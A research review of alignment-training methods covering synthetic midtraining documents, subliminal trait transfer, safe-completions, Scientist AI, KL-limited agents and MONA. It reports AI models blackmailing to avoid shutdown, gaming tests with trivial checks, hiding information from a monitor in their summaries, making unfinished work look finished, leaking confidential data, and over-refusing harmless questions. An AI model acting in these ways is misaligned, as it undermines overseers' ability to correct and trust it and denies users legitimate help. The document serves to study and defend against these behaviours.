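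Synthetic data could make a model more capable because most human-written text on the web is poor and little of it shows expert work. Developers can use computing power to produce and check better examples, much as they do when a model practises on hard problems.

The safety argument for synthetic data is that developers would control everything the model reads. They could leave out instructions for making weapons and show the values they want in thousands of different situations. The boldest version would also teach the model a slightly false picture of the world, which might include a software flaw that doesn't exist or a laboratory that fills any order without checks. A model that planned an attack would then reveal itself by trying to use one of them during testing, where it could do no harm.

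In *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024), Roger Dearnaley worked out what such a dataset might contain. The title refers to Richard Sutton's essay, which argues that simple methods with a lot of data and computing usually beat ingenious ones. Dearnaley thinks a model trained on human writing learns deceit and power-seeking along with everything else. Post-training makes such behaviour rarer, but a well-chosen prompt can bring it back.

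He first considers a dataset in which every character is selfless, but rejects it because a model trained on it would know nothing about real people and might react badly on meeting them. He therefore proposes a design in which the model would understand selfishness without acting on it. The training data would combine text that shows people as they are with text about AI characters, with clear markers between the two. The AI characters always act for the good of humanity and comment whenever a person in the text behaves badly. When someone uses the finished model, software starts it in the AI's voice and stops the output if the model starts to leave that voice.

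Dearnaley estimates that a model with roughly human abilities would need up to a quadrillion tokens, or about ten billion books. At $10,000 a book, human authors would cost $100 trillion. Having a model write and review the text in about ten passes would cost around $40 billion at 2024 prices, compared with about $100 billion for the training run itself. The $40 billion would be a large financial safety tax, though developers would need a lot of synthetic data at that scale anyway.

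Deciding what the data should say is the harder problem. A commenter objected that people would make systematic errors in such a dataset, and that models helping them would make more. Dearnaley had suggested that several copies of a model could check each other. If each copy independently behaves badly 1% of the time, at least two out of three do so together only about 0.03% of the time. But copies that learned the same mistake from the same data would fail together. Dearnaley accepted the point, but replied that the first model only has to be good enough to want to improve and to help find the flaws in its own training data.

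His own example shows how much depends on the design. The AI characters he describes would lie, steal or use force if that served humanity best, and would accept a shutdown only if someone convinced them that they were faulty. He considers this an advantage, but many developers would call it a failure of alignment, and the model would learn it from a dataset with no mistakes by his standards.

### Adding one per cent

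Nobody has built Dearnaley's dataset, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller intervention in *Alignment Pretraining*. They suspected that models learn how an AI behaves partly from training text about AIs, including science fiction and research papers about machines that deceive people. If so, training a model on warnings about misaligned AI could help make it misaligned.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included better material. This second stage, which comes before post-training, is called midtraining. The models differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, discarding about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents,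 in which AIs faced a difficult choice and behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other). The documents took the form of news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it appear to follow them while being loyal to the model's own values. The researchers generated synthetic documents for 2,671 of the questions, around 2,800 of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

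| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents, AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents, AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm. Adding good examples helped much more, and it also worked on questions the added documents didn't cover. Tice and colleagues explain that the filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs in such situations, whereas the added documents often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

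The difference remained after post-training, in which all the models went through the same fine-tuning on demonstrations and preferred answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary data made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the model that had read good examples did so 9% of the time. Strangely, the model that had read about AIs behaving badly also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan experiment, that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen it.

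Developers don't need to add the synthetic documents from the start of pretraining. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them at the very end of pretraining made the bad choice 15.2% of the time afterwards, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many throughout. Developers could therefore train a model they already have on the documents.

### The cost in ability

After post-training, Tice and colleagues gave the models seven standard tests of ability. The average score was 49% for the model trained on ordinary data and 45% for the one trained with good examples throughout. Adding the examples late instead reduced the gap to 2 points.

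Some individual scores changed more than the averages. The model trained on the documents throughout lost 11 points on a test of school science and 11 on one of everyday physical reasoning, but none on following instructions. The models trained on them late kept most of the science score and lost 6 points on a broad exam. The creators of the original web data had tuned it to produce high scores on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower them. Each model was also trained only once, because a run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary by chance.

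The loss may come from adding documents on any subject, rather than from making the model safer. Adding 1% of documents about medieval farming, for example, might cause as large a loss. Testing this would require training another model with added documents unrelated to AI.

### Would the gain survive outside the test?

Choosing between two written options tests whether a model can recognise what a good AI would do, not whether it would act that way, and the options make the moral question obvious. In real work, a model might have to notice for itself that a shortcut breaks a rule, after hours of steps and with a reward for finishing. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to be tested on tasks like that. Their post-training also left out outcome-based reinforcement learning, the part of modern training that Byrnes thinks makes models ruthless.

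In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI repeated part of the experiment with a more capable model and included the missing stage. The model was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems with checked answers, and gave none of them safety training.

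On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In conversation, good and bad documents had similar effects on most tests, and both copies behaved at least as well as the third. When the model acted as an agent, including on impossible coding tasks that tempted it to cheat, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

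OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment, whether the examples are good or bad, may make the subject more prominent in the model and help it learn good conduct later. It also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few and that the documents were all of one kind. The three copies did about equally well on hard science and programming questions, so the documents did not noticeably weaken the model, but their benefit was also hard to find.

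During reinforcement learning, the models' scores improved on every conversational test except one about blackmail, although none of that training was about safety. Training for results did not generally make these models behave worse, which bears directly on Byrnes's argument but doesn't refute his expectation about far more capable agents.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic had better results with documents written for a particular model. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In support of this, a Claude model misbehaved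 more in one such scenario when the AI in it had a different name.

Training the model on about ten thousand examples of good behavior in dilemmas similar to the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers used replies that discussed the model's values and ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The best data was less like the test and consisted of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

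The researchers also tried training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs acting well. The stories did not target blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. Training on both the documents and the stories cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related work, Anthropic found that demonstrations of good conduct worked better when the model first trained on documents explaining its rules.

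The gains lasted through further reinforcement learning, but the researchers chose tasks that target harmlessness. Training that rewards completing tasks could have a different effect, since blackmail would help the model reach its goal in the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encourage cheating.

### When later training pulls the other way

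In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how much conflicting training it takes to undo the effect of such documents. In their fictional setting, a model assigns ships to trade routes and can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter of seven rules. Some models read documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximised profit. The team then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the models could learn which motive to adopt only from the documents.

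When the two motives conflicted, the largest model, with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on documents about the charter. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had trained on 190 million tokens of midtraining data. In conversation, it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so testing the model by talking to it would not have revealed the change.

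Rules had a weaker effect when they appeared only in the documents. The researchers left two of the seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples, and the model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on text about the charter. The gain shrank when the researchers also removed demonstrations of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

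The effect also weakened when training switched from demonstrations to rewards. In another model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew.

These results weaken the hope that documents alone could protect a model from flawed rewards, since reward hacking can also start from a very small share of attempts. The charter was also an easier case in one respect, because the models had no earlier beliefs about it. Jose and Stastny found that synthetic documents steer later learning fairly predictably when they create a new association, but unpredictably when they are meant to replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

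### Could a capable model see through the documents?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post from June 2026, warns that more capable models might be good enough at judging where text comes from to recognise the synthetic documents as fabricated, since they describe events that nothing else in the training data mentions. Such a model might conclude that its developers gave it a false picture of the world because they didn't trust it. Human stories include a character in a similar position, the child of controlling parents who learns the truth and rebels. A model that took on this character might deceive its developers, and later training might not remove this behaviour because the model learned it in pretraining.

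The post's author calls the argument speculative, and no experiment supports it directly. A commenter replied that a model given good examples might resent having read them, but that a model without them is more likely to resent its later training. The commenter also cited a 2025 study in which a model was about as likely to absorb a document's content whether or not its source seemed reliable. The author answered that the same study found implanted beliefs fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The study also used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion.

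Another commenter doubted that a model would single these documents out. To do so, it would have to understand its situation while still reading them, or remember them in detail later. By then it would have read plenty of synthetic text written for other purposes. The author thought the purpose would matter, because exercises that teach a skill don't interfere with what a model believes about the world.

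Everyone in the exchange liked the idea of telling the model what the documents are for. That would remove most of the deception, and the commenter who proposed it doubted that it would reduce the benefit. The stories that Kutasov and colleagues used were clearly fictional, so they didn't require the model to believe anything false. The worry about deception applies much more strongly to the plan to raise a model in a false world with planted bait, which works only if the model never finds out.

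### Traits that pass from one model to another

When a model writes training data, the data can carry more than its developers intended. Cloud and colleagues described one form of this in 2025, called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the text picks up the trait. According to the summary in Dixit's *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), this happens when the teacher and student share the same base model.

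A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ, and training moves the teacher to θ + δ, where δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J measures how much each weight affects the output. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The dot product of that direction with δ is |Jδ|², which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved, which can include the change that produced the trait. The calculation doesn't show this for a student that started from different weights.

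Some traits also pass between model families, so a developer can't rule out transfer by using a teacher from another family. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used a Google model, Gemma 3, as the teacher and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the student. The researchers filtered out suspicious words and had a model review each example. Both defences caught an ordinary planted behaviour, but they flagged the Gemma data about as often as harmless data. Rewording the text or using a stronger reviewer reduced the transfer only slightly.

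Dixit found a similar problem with data for agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent using computer tools that sometimes did something harmful, such as slowing down another program or opening files without permission. Dixit trained copies of Llama 3.3 on these records, on the same records with the harmful steps removed, or on records that were harmless from the start, then tested whether they would leak confidential information in a fictional scenario.

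| Records used for training | Rate of leaking |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public collection of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful, with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit infers that the teacher's instructions to misbehave had affected the whole record, but does not identify how. Even harmless records raised the rate, much as harmless exercises weakened refusals in Shao and colleagues' study of self-training. The models lost no ability on a broad exam, so a developer who tested only ability would have missed the effect. But the effect may be narrow, because the scenario used a single prompt and the trained models showed no scheming in a different set of tests.

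Google DeepMind's interpretability team met the same difficulty in Gemini. An earlier Google DeepMind post had traced most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, not to reinforcement learning, though the team did not want to apply this to other models. Deleting the bad examples from the fine-tuning data often did very little, even though this finding suggested it should help.

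In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which it fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests from the training data of Olmo, an openly documented model, and varied which model wrote the replies. The team measured three traits: blackmail in a contrived scenario, doubt that the year was 2026, and negative emotion when someone repeatedly told the model it was wrong. Blackmail and doubt about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the replies, but not when models outside the Gemini family wrote them. Negative emotion fell when the team switched to the Olmo requests, and it made little difference which model wrote the replies.

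The team then picked out the 734 requests where a reply mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's replies to those requests with the other models' replies removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the requests had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 requests that involved role-play. The teacher and student had different starting weights, which the team counts as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause. The remaining examples may contain milder versions of the trait, or the student may infer what sort of character would write them and adopt that character's other traits.

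Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI did less than adding good examples. Developers who find a bad trait in model-written data may do better to have a different model rewrite the relevant part than to cut it out. Rewriting doesn't shrink the dataset, but developers first have to know which trait to look for.

### Helping as far as safety allows

The usual defence against misuse is to train a model to refuse, which can weaken it. The model that Lee and colleagues trained only to refuse hazardous biology questions did much worse on a broad exam because it also refused harmless questions. The loss came largely from limiting the model to either answering in full or not answering at all.

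*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests that look malicious, so it fails when a harmful request sounds innocent. OpenAI's o3 gave full calculations for setting off fireworks from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording made it sound dangerous. The new method, called safe-completions, bases training on the reply instead. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the reply's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s.

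Suppose a user asks how to build a firing circuit for fireworks, and each reply's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score (the scores here are invented). Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains the relevant safety standards and offers a checklist for a licensed supplier might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The formula still allows some trade-off between safety and helpfulness. A reply that breaks the rules slightly might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the reward for the safe reply with the checklist.

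To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model like o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It gave them about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the replies. The safe-completions version gave safe replies more often on ambiguous requests, which could have been either innocent or harmful, and the two were about equally safe on clearly innocent and clearly malicious ones. Among the safe replies, those from the safe-completions version were slightly more helpful on innocent and ambiguous requests and, on a scale from 1 to 4, more than one point more helpful on malicious ones.

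This method improved both scores at once, like recipe C in the invented comparison, which suggests that refusal training had been reducing helpfulness more than safety required. The large gain on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and the new method trains the model to add advice or alternatives. The requests were also all related to safety, so the comparison doesn't measure mathematics, programming or other general skills. It also covers only misuse, so it can't show whether a model has aims of its own.

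The formula could still help with one alignment problem, in which a model earns its reward by pretending not to know the answer. Under safe-completions, that reply should score badly for helpfulness, while an open refusal with a clear reason scores better. But the graders must be able to tell the two apart, and the suspect grader in GPT-6 Astra's training is a reminder that they can get this wrong.

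## What other routes to capable and safe systems have been proposed?

Safe-completions and documents about well-behaved AIs adjust the training of today's language models but don't change where their abilities come from. Other researchers want to change the source of those abilities or limit how training uses rewards. Their proposals respond to Byrnes's argument that a competent system either imitates people or searches for actions that achieve a goal, that imitation can't go far past human data, and that goal-directed search is ruthless by default. To answer it, a proposal has to show that one of these claims is false or give developers a way to make it false.

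### A predictor with no goals of its own

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a design called Scientist AI in February 2025. The system would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio, who led the work, founded a nonprofit called LawZero that June to build it. He and his colleagues want it to help scientists do research, developers check the actions AI agents propose, and safety researchers work out how to build superintelligence.

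Scientist AI is built around a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a 5% probability to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model instead assigns probabilities to the words that could come next, so it can give a popular falsehood a high probability.

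Developers would first rewrite the training data so that the Predictor doesn't learn to talk like the people in it. LawZero calls this step contextualization. Developers would record measurements, proved theorems and program outputs as facts, and almost everything else as statements someone made, with the source and date. They would treat the truth of each statement as an unknown for the Predictor to estimate.

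Suppose a blog says that a herbal tea cures colds. Before reading it, the Predictor gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. It estimates that such a blog would print the claim 80% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false (these numbers are invented). Reading the blog raises the probability to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or 33%. A model trained to continue the blog would instead learn to recommend the tea. Similarly, a diary in which someone plots revenge would teach the Predictor that people plot revenge, without training it to write as a plotter.

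The other safeguard is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what the Predictor's answers cause. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. The Predictor trains only on a fixed collection of past data, so it can't get a better score by changing the world. This rules out some ordinary commercial practices, such as comparing two versions after release and keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that would favour a version that made its forecasts come true.

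Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a mathematical condition. Roughly, training must not distinguish between two Predictors that differ only in which of two equally likely futures they bring about. Imagine a marker that moves left or right along a line, and a published forecast that influences its next move. Let b(z) be the forecaster's rightward pull on the marker at position z. A forecaster that meets the condition must have b(−z) = −b(z). It can't steer the marker to +5, because that would mean pulling right at both −3 and +3. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it could still steer the marker to zero, because that means pulling right at −3 and left at +3, which the condition allows. They apply the condition to the training, not to each half-trained Predictor, which will make lopsided mistakes.

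### What surrounds the Predictor

A Predictor that only answers questions can't run a company, so ordinary, inspectable software would query it and decide what to do with the answers. Before releasing an answer, the software gets the Predictor's estimates of how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds it. If the chance of harm with the answer withheld were 0.1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 430.

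The same check could apply to another AI's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system permits the patch only if they fall within safety limits that people have set.

This challenges the claim that competence comes only from imitation or goal-directed search, since the Predictor's competence would come from explaining data. It doesn't fully answer Byrnes, who distinguishes what a system believes from how it chooses actions. The Predictor supplies the beliefs, but something else still has to propose experiments, business plans or new theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that probabilities are enough for designing experiments, because a researcher can ask which experiment would best distinguish between two theories. For longer projects, the surrounding software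 would have to search many possible plans. If it kept searching until one passed the safety check, it would also be searching for plans that the check passes by mistake. Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't cover the safety of such agents.

### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues worry that training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the check in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and prove that

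P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 1 in 10 million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a single network gives all the answers, so its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If one Predictor in 1,000 classified flattery as harmless, that misconception could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and R would be at least 0.001. Bengio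 and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Their design also requires training to include plenty of questions about harm, which should correct such a misconception if the questions cover it.

The theorem's proof assumes that C is finite and then takes only a few lines of algebra. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the conditions, and nobody can calculate R or C in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't show that R is small. The argument also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or hazards that the data give no reason to suspect.

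So far the evidence is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues leave tests of the data rewriting to future work, and they specify what it must achieve but give no algorithm for it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that November, reports that LawZero is still building the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

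Bengio has said that an AI used as a safety check must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That would mean rewriting trillions of tokens and then training a Predictor on the scale of the leading models, which could be expensive. The Predictor would also withhold some useful answers. But its supporters expect more computing power to make it both more accurate and safer, because training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the Predictor closer to it. If that held in practice, the tension that Byrnes describes would not arise inside the Predictor, though it could return in any agent built around it.

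### Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

Developers can also let a system pursue rewards but penalise it for behaving unlike a person. They first train an imitator, π₀, and then train an agent, π, to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trilemma argument, here comparing the agent with the imitator. In bits, it is the average of log₂(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the agent's actions a, and λ sets the penalty per bit. The penalty is meant to make goal-directed search less ruthless by discouraging actions a human would be unlikely to take.

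Suppose the imitator would take some action once in 2²⁰ (about a million) times. An agent that always takes it diverges from the imitator by 20 bits. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.2 points of reward, so the agent still gains from a trick that raises its reward from 0.5 to 1.

Developers could instead set a firm budget. With 20 bits per task, the agent could take for certain one action that the imitator would take about once in a million times, but it would then have to behave like the imitator for the rest of the task. Alternatively, it could make 20 choices that the imitator would each make with probability one half. Because the divergence is an average, the agent could also take an action that the imitator would take once in 2⁵⁰ times, or about once in a quadrillion, in roughly 40% of tasks if it behaved exactly like the imitator in the others.

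The limit also restricts what an agent can do. It lets the agent reliably produce a proof that the imitator would find once in a million attempts. But an answer that the imitator would give once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, the sort Byrnes said might confuse him, requires a limit of 332 bits.

Cohen and colleagues call the principle behind this method "don't do anything I wouldn't do", and argue that it can fail for advanced agents. Developers can measure the agent's distance only from a model of a person, not from the person, and a careful model doesn't rule out things it has no evidence about. Suppose a trusted engineer would never delete a safety log. An imitator with no data on the engineer in some situation might give deletion a one-in-a-million chance there. An agent that deletes the log then diverges from the imitator by only about 20 bits, although its divergence from the real engineer is infinite.

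Their main theorem shows how small the penalty for extreme behaviour can become. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. One program describes the person correctly, and another does the same until some event happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. If adding this exception takes 20 more bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. As long as the event has never happened, the two programs predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data can separate them. When it does happen, the agent incurs a penalty of about 20 bits for starting to act like the second program, and almost none afterwards.

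In general, the number of bits needed is at most d + K(U) + K(E) + K(n), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that specifies x, U is the reward, E is the new event, n is a number the planning program needs, and d is a small constant. None of these terms depends on how safely the person behaves. More data helps very little, because simple new events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

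No one can build that ideal imitator, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher, and unmodified Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was how positive an automatic rater judged the student's replies to be. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but an agent that discovered a rewarding strategy ignored it, and a higher penalty stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore gave the agent a total budget for each conversation of either 14 or 29 bits (10 or 20 in the natural-logarithm units they use).

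The agents learned to stay silent as the teacher, because the student then tended to stay silent too, and the rater gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that the imitator predicted silence, so continuing used little more of it. With the larger budget, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the unmodified Mixtral to the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time, and to the agent with the smaller budget 85% of the time.

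A budget of 14 bits should mean that at least one real conversation in about 22,000 looks like this. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many teachers would keep silent after a student said "I didn't want to bother you." The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, so they advise developers to measure total divergence, not the average per token. The experiment confirms that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, inhuman pattern with little divergence. The harm here was a rude teacher, though, and the experiment doesn't confirm that seizing control would take as little divergence.

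Their alternative is "don't do anything I mightn't do". It uses the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had described, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If even one plausible model gives the engineer no chance of deleting the log, the imitator gives deletion a probability of zero, and no budget allows it. They prove that, with high probability, an agent that stays within its budget relative to this imitator also stays within the same budget relative to the person.

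When the plausible models disagree, the agent may have no permitted action and have to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues accept that this could limit superhuman ability, and describe the result as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several models together, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

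### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how training uses the future. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so a step that looks pointless now can become a habit if it pays off later. That is how a program learns a long strategy, and also how it learns to prepare a cheat several steps ahead. MONA, developed at Google DeepMind, stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It credits an action only with

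immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

An overseer, either a person or a model, judges how useful each of the agent's steps will be for the rest of the task, without seeing the step's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones that make sense to the overseer.

Silver and Sutton complained that experts mark down good ideas they don't understand, and wanted to remove that limit. MONA keeps that limit but can still take a system past imitation. Judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so an overseer may recognise a good plan they would never have thought of. This is a reason to doubt that a system has to learn from results to surpass the people it learned from.

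Farquhar and colleagues built three test environments in which cheating takes more than one step. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. The pattern appeared across ten training runs of each method.

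In the second, the model rewrote invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that passed the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, because it had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably when the correct decision was to give her the loan. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that the same finances needed careful consideration. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the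 nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The third was a small grid where a program pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the program can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, the program scores 0.90 without the trick and 1.70 with it. A program trained to look far enough ahead learned the trick, but one trained with MONA did not. The researchers then added errors to the overseer's judgements. With large errors, the program had to look further ahead to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a setting where it performed well and didn't cheat.

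The overseer has to base its approval on judgement, not on results. In another version of the loan test, the overseer scored the first step by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking whether the decision was right. The hidden code came back, because the first step was again rewarded for influencing the outcome.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming test, for example, the model could write a program that looks up the expected answers. Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but a very capable agent might do serious harm even in a short one. The agent also has a reason to make its steps look good to the overseer. Greenblatt complained that Claude had learned to make unfinished work look finished, and training on the overseer's approval could reward that too. MONA does remove the incentive to set up a deception for later, which worried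 Hubinger most about training on long tasks.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough for those. They illustrate MONA's drawback with AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled experts during its match against Lee Sedol and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so a program trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off for MONA between an agent's capacity for such surprises and the strength of people's evidence that its plans are good, but they don't claim that every method must face it.

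### Letting a proof checker give the reward

Move 37 was safe to reward because the rules of Go define winning exactly, and formal proofs can be checked with the same certainty. Training on such proofs is as goal-directed as any search Byrnes describes, but dishonest attempts have little chance of passing an exact check. This removes most of the advantage that treacherous patterns had in his exchange rate. The results of autumn 2026 show how capable a system can become in a field with such a check.

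Some loopholes remain because a checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone writes a theorem about numbers and mistakenly requires them to be both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so almost any claim about them has a valid proof. A model rewarded for proofs could learn to look for such mistakes, especially if it also wrote the formal statements. Developers also have to keep the checker and its files out of the model's reach, as they do with programming tests. They would still need safety training, because refusals can weaken while answers improve, as happened with Absolute Zero.

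Most work has no exact check, which limits this approach. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If a fifth of the hours in a research project go on work that a program can check, an AI that did all of that work instantly would still leave 80% of the hours. Developers can make more tasks checkable by writing exact specifications, as Zhang and colleagues did for programs that control permissions. But nobody has an exact specification of a good economic policy or a kind reply, and a rough one would bring reward hacking back.

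### Building concern for people into the reward

Byrnes accepts that goal-directed search is ruthless by default, and wants to change what it searches for. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he proposes writing a reward function that would give a brain-like AI an equivalent of human social instincts, so that it would value kindness and following norms for their own sake. He calls this an unsolved problem and a major research interest of his.

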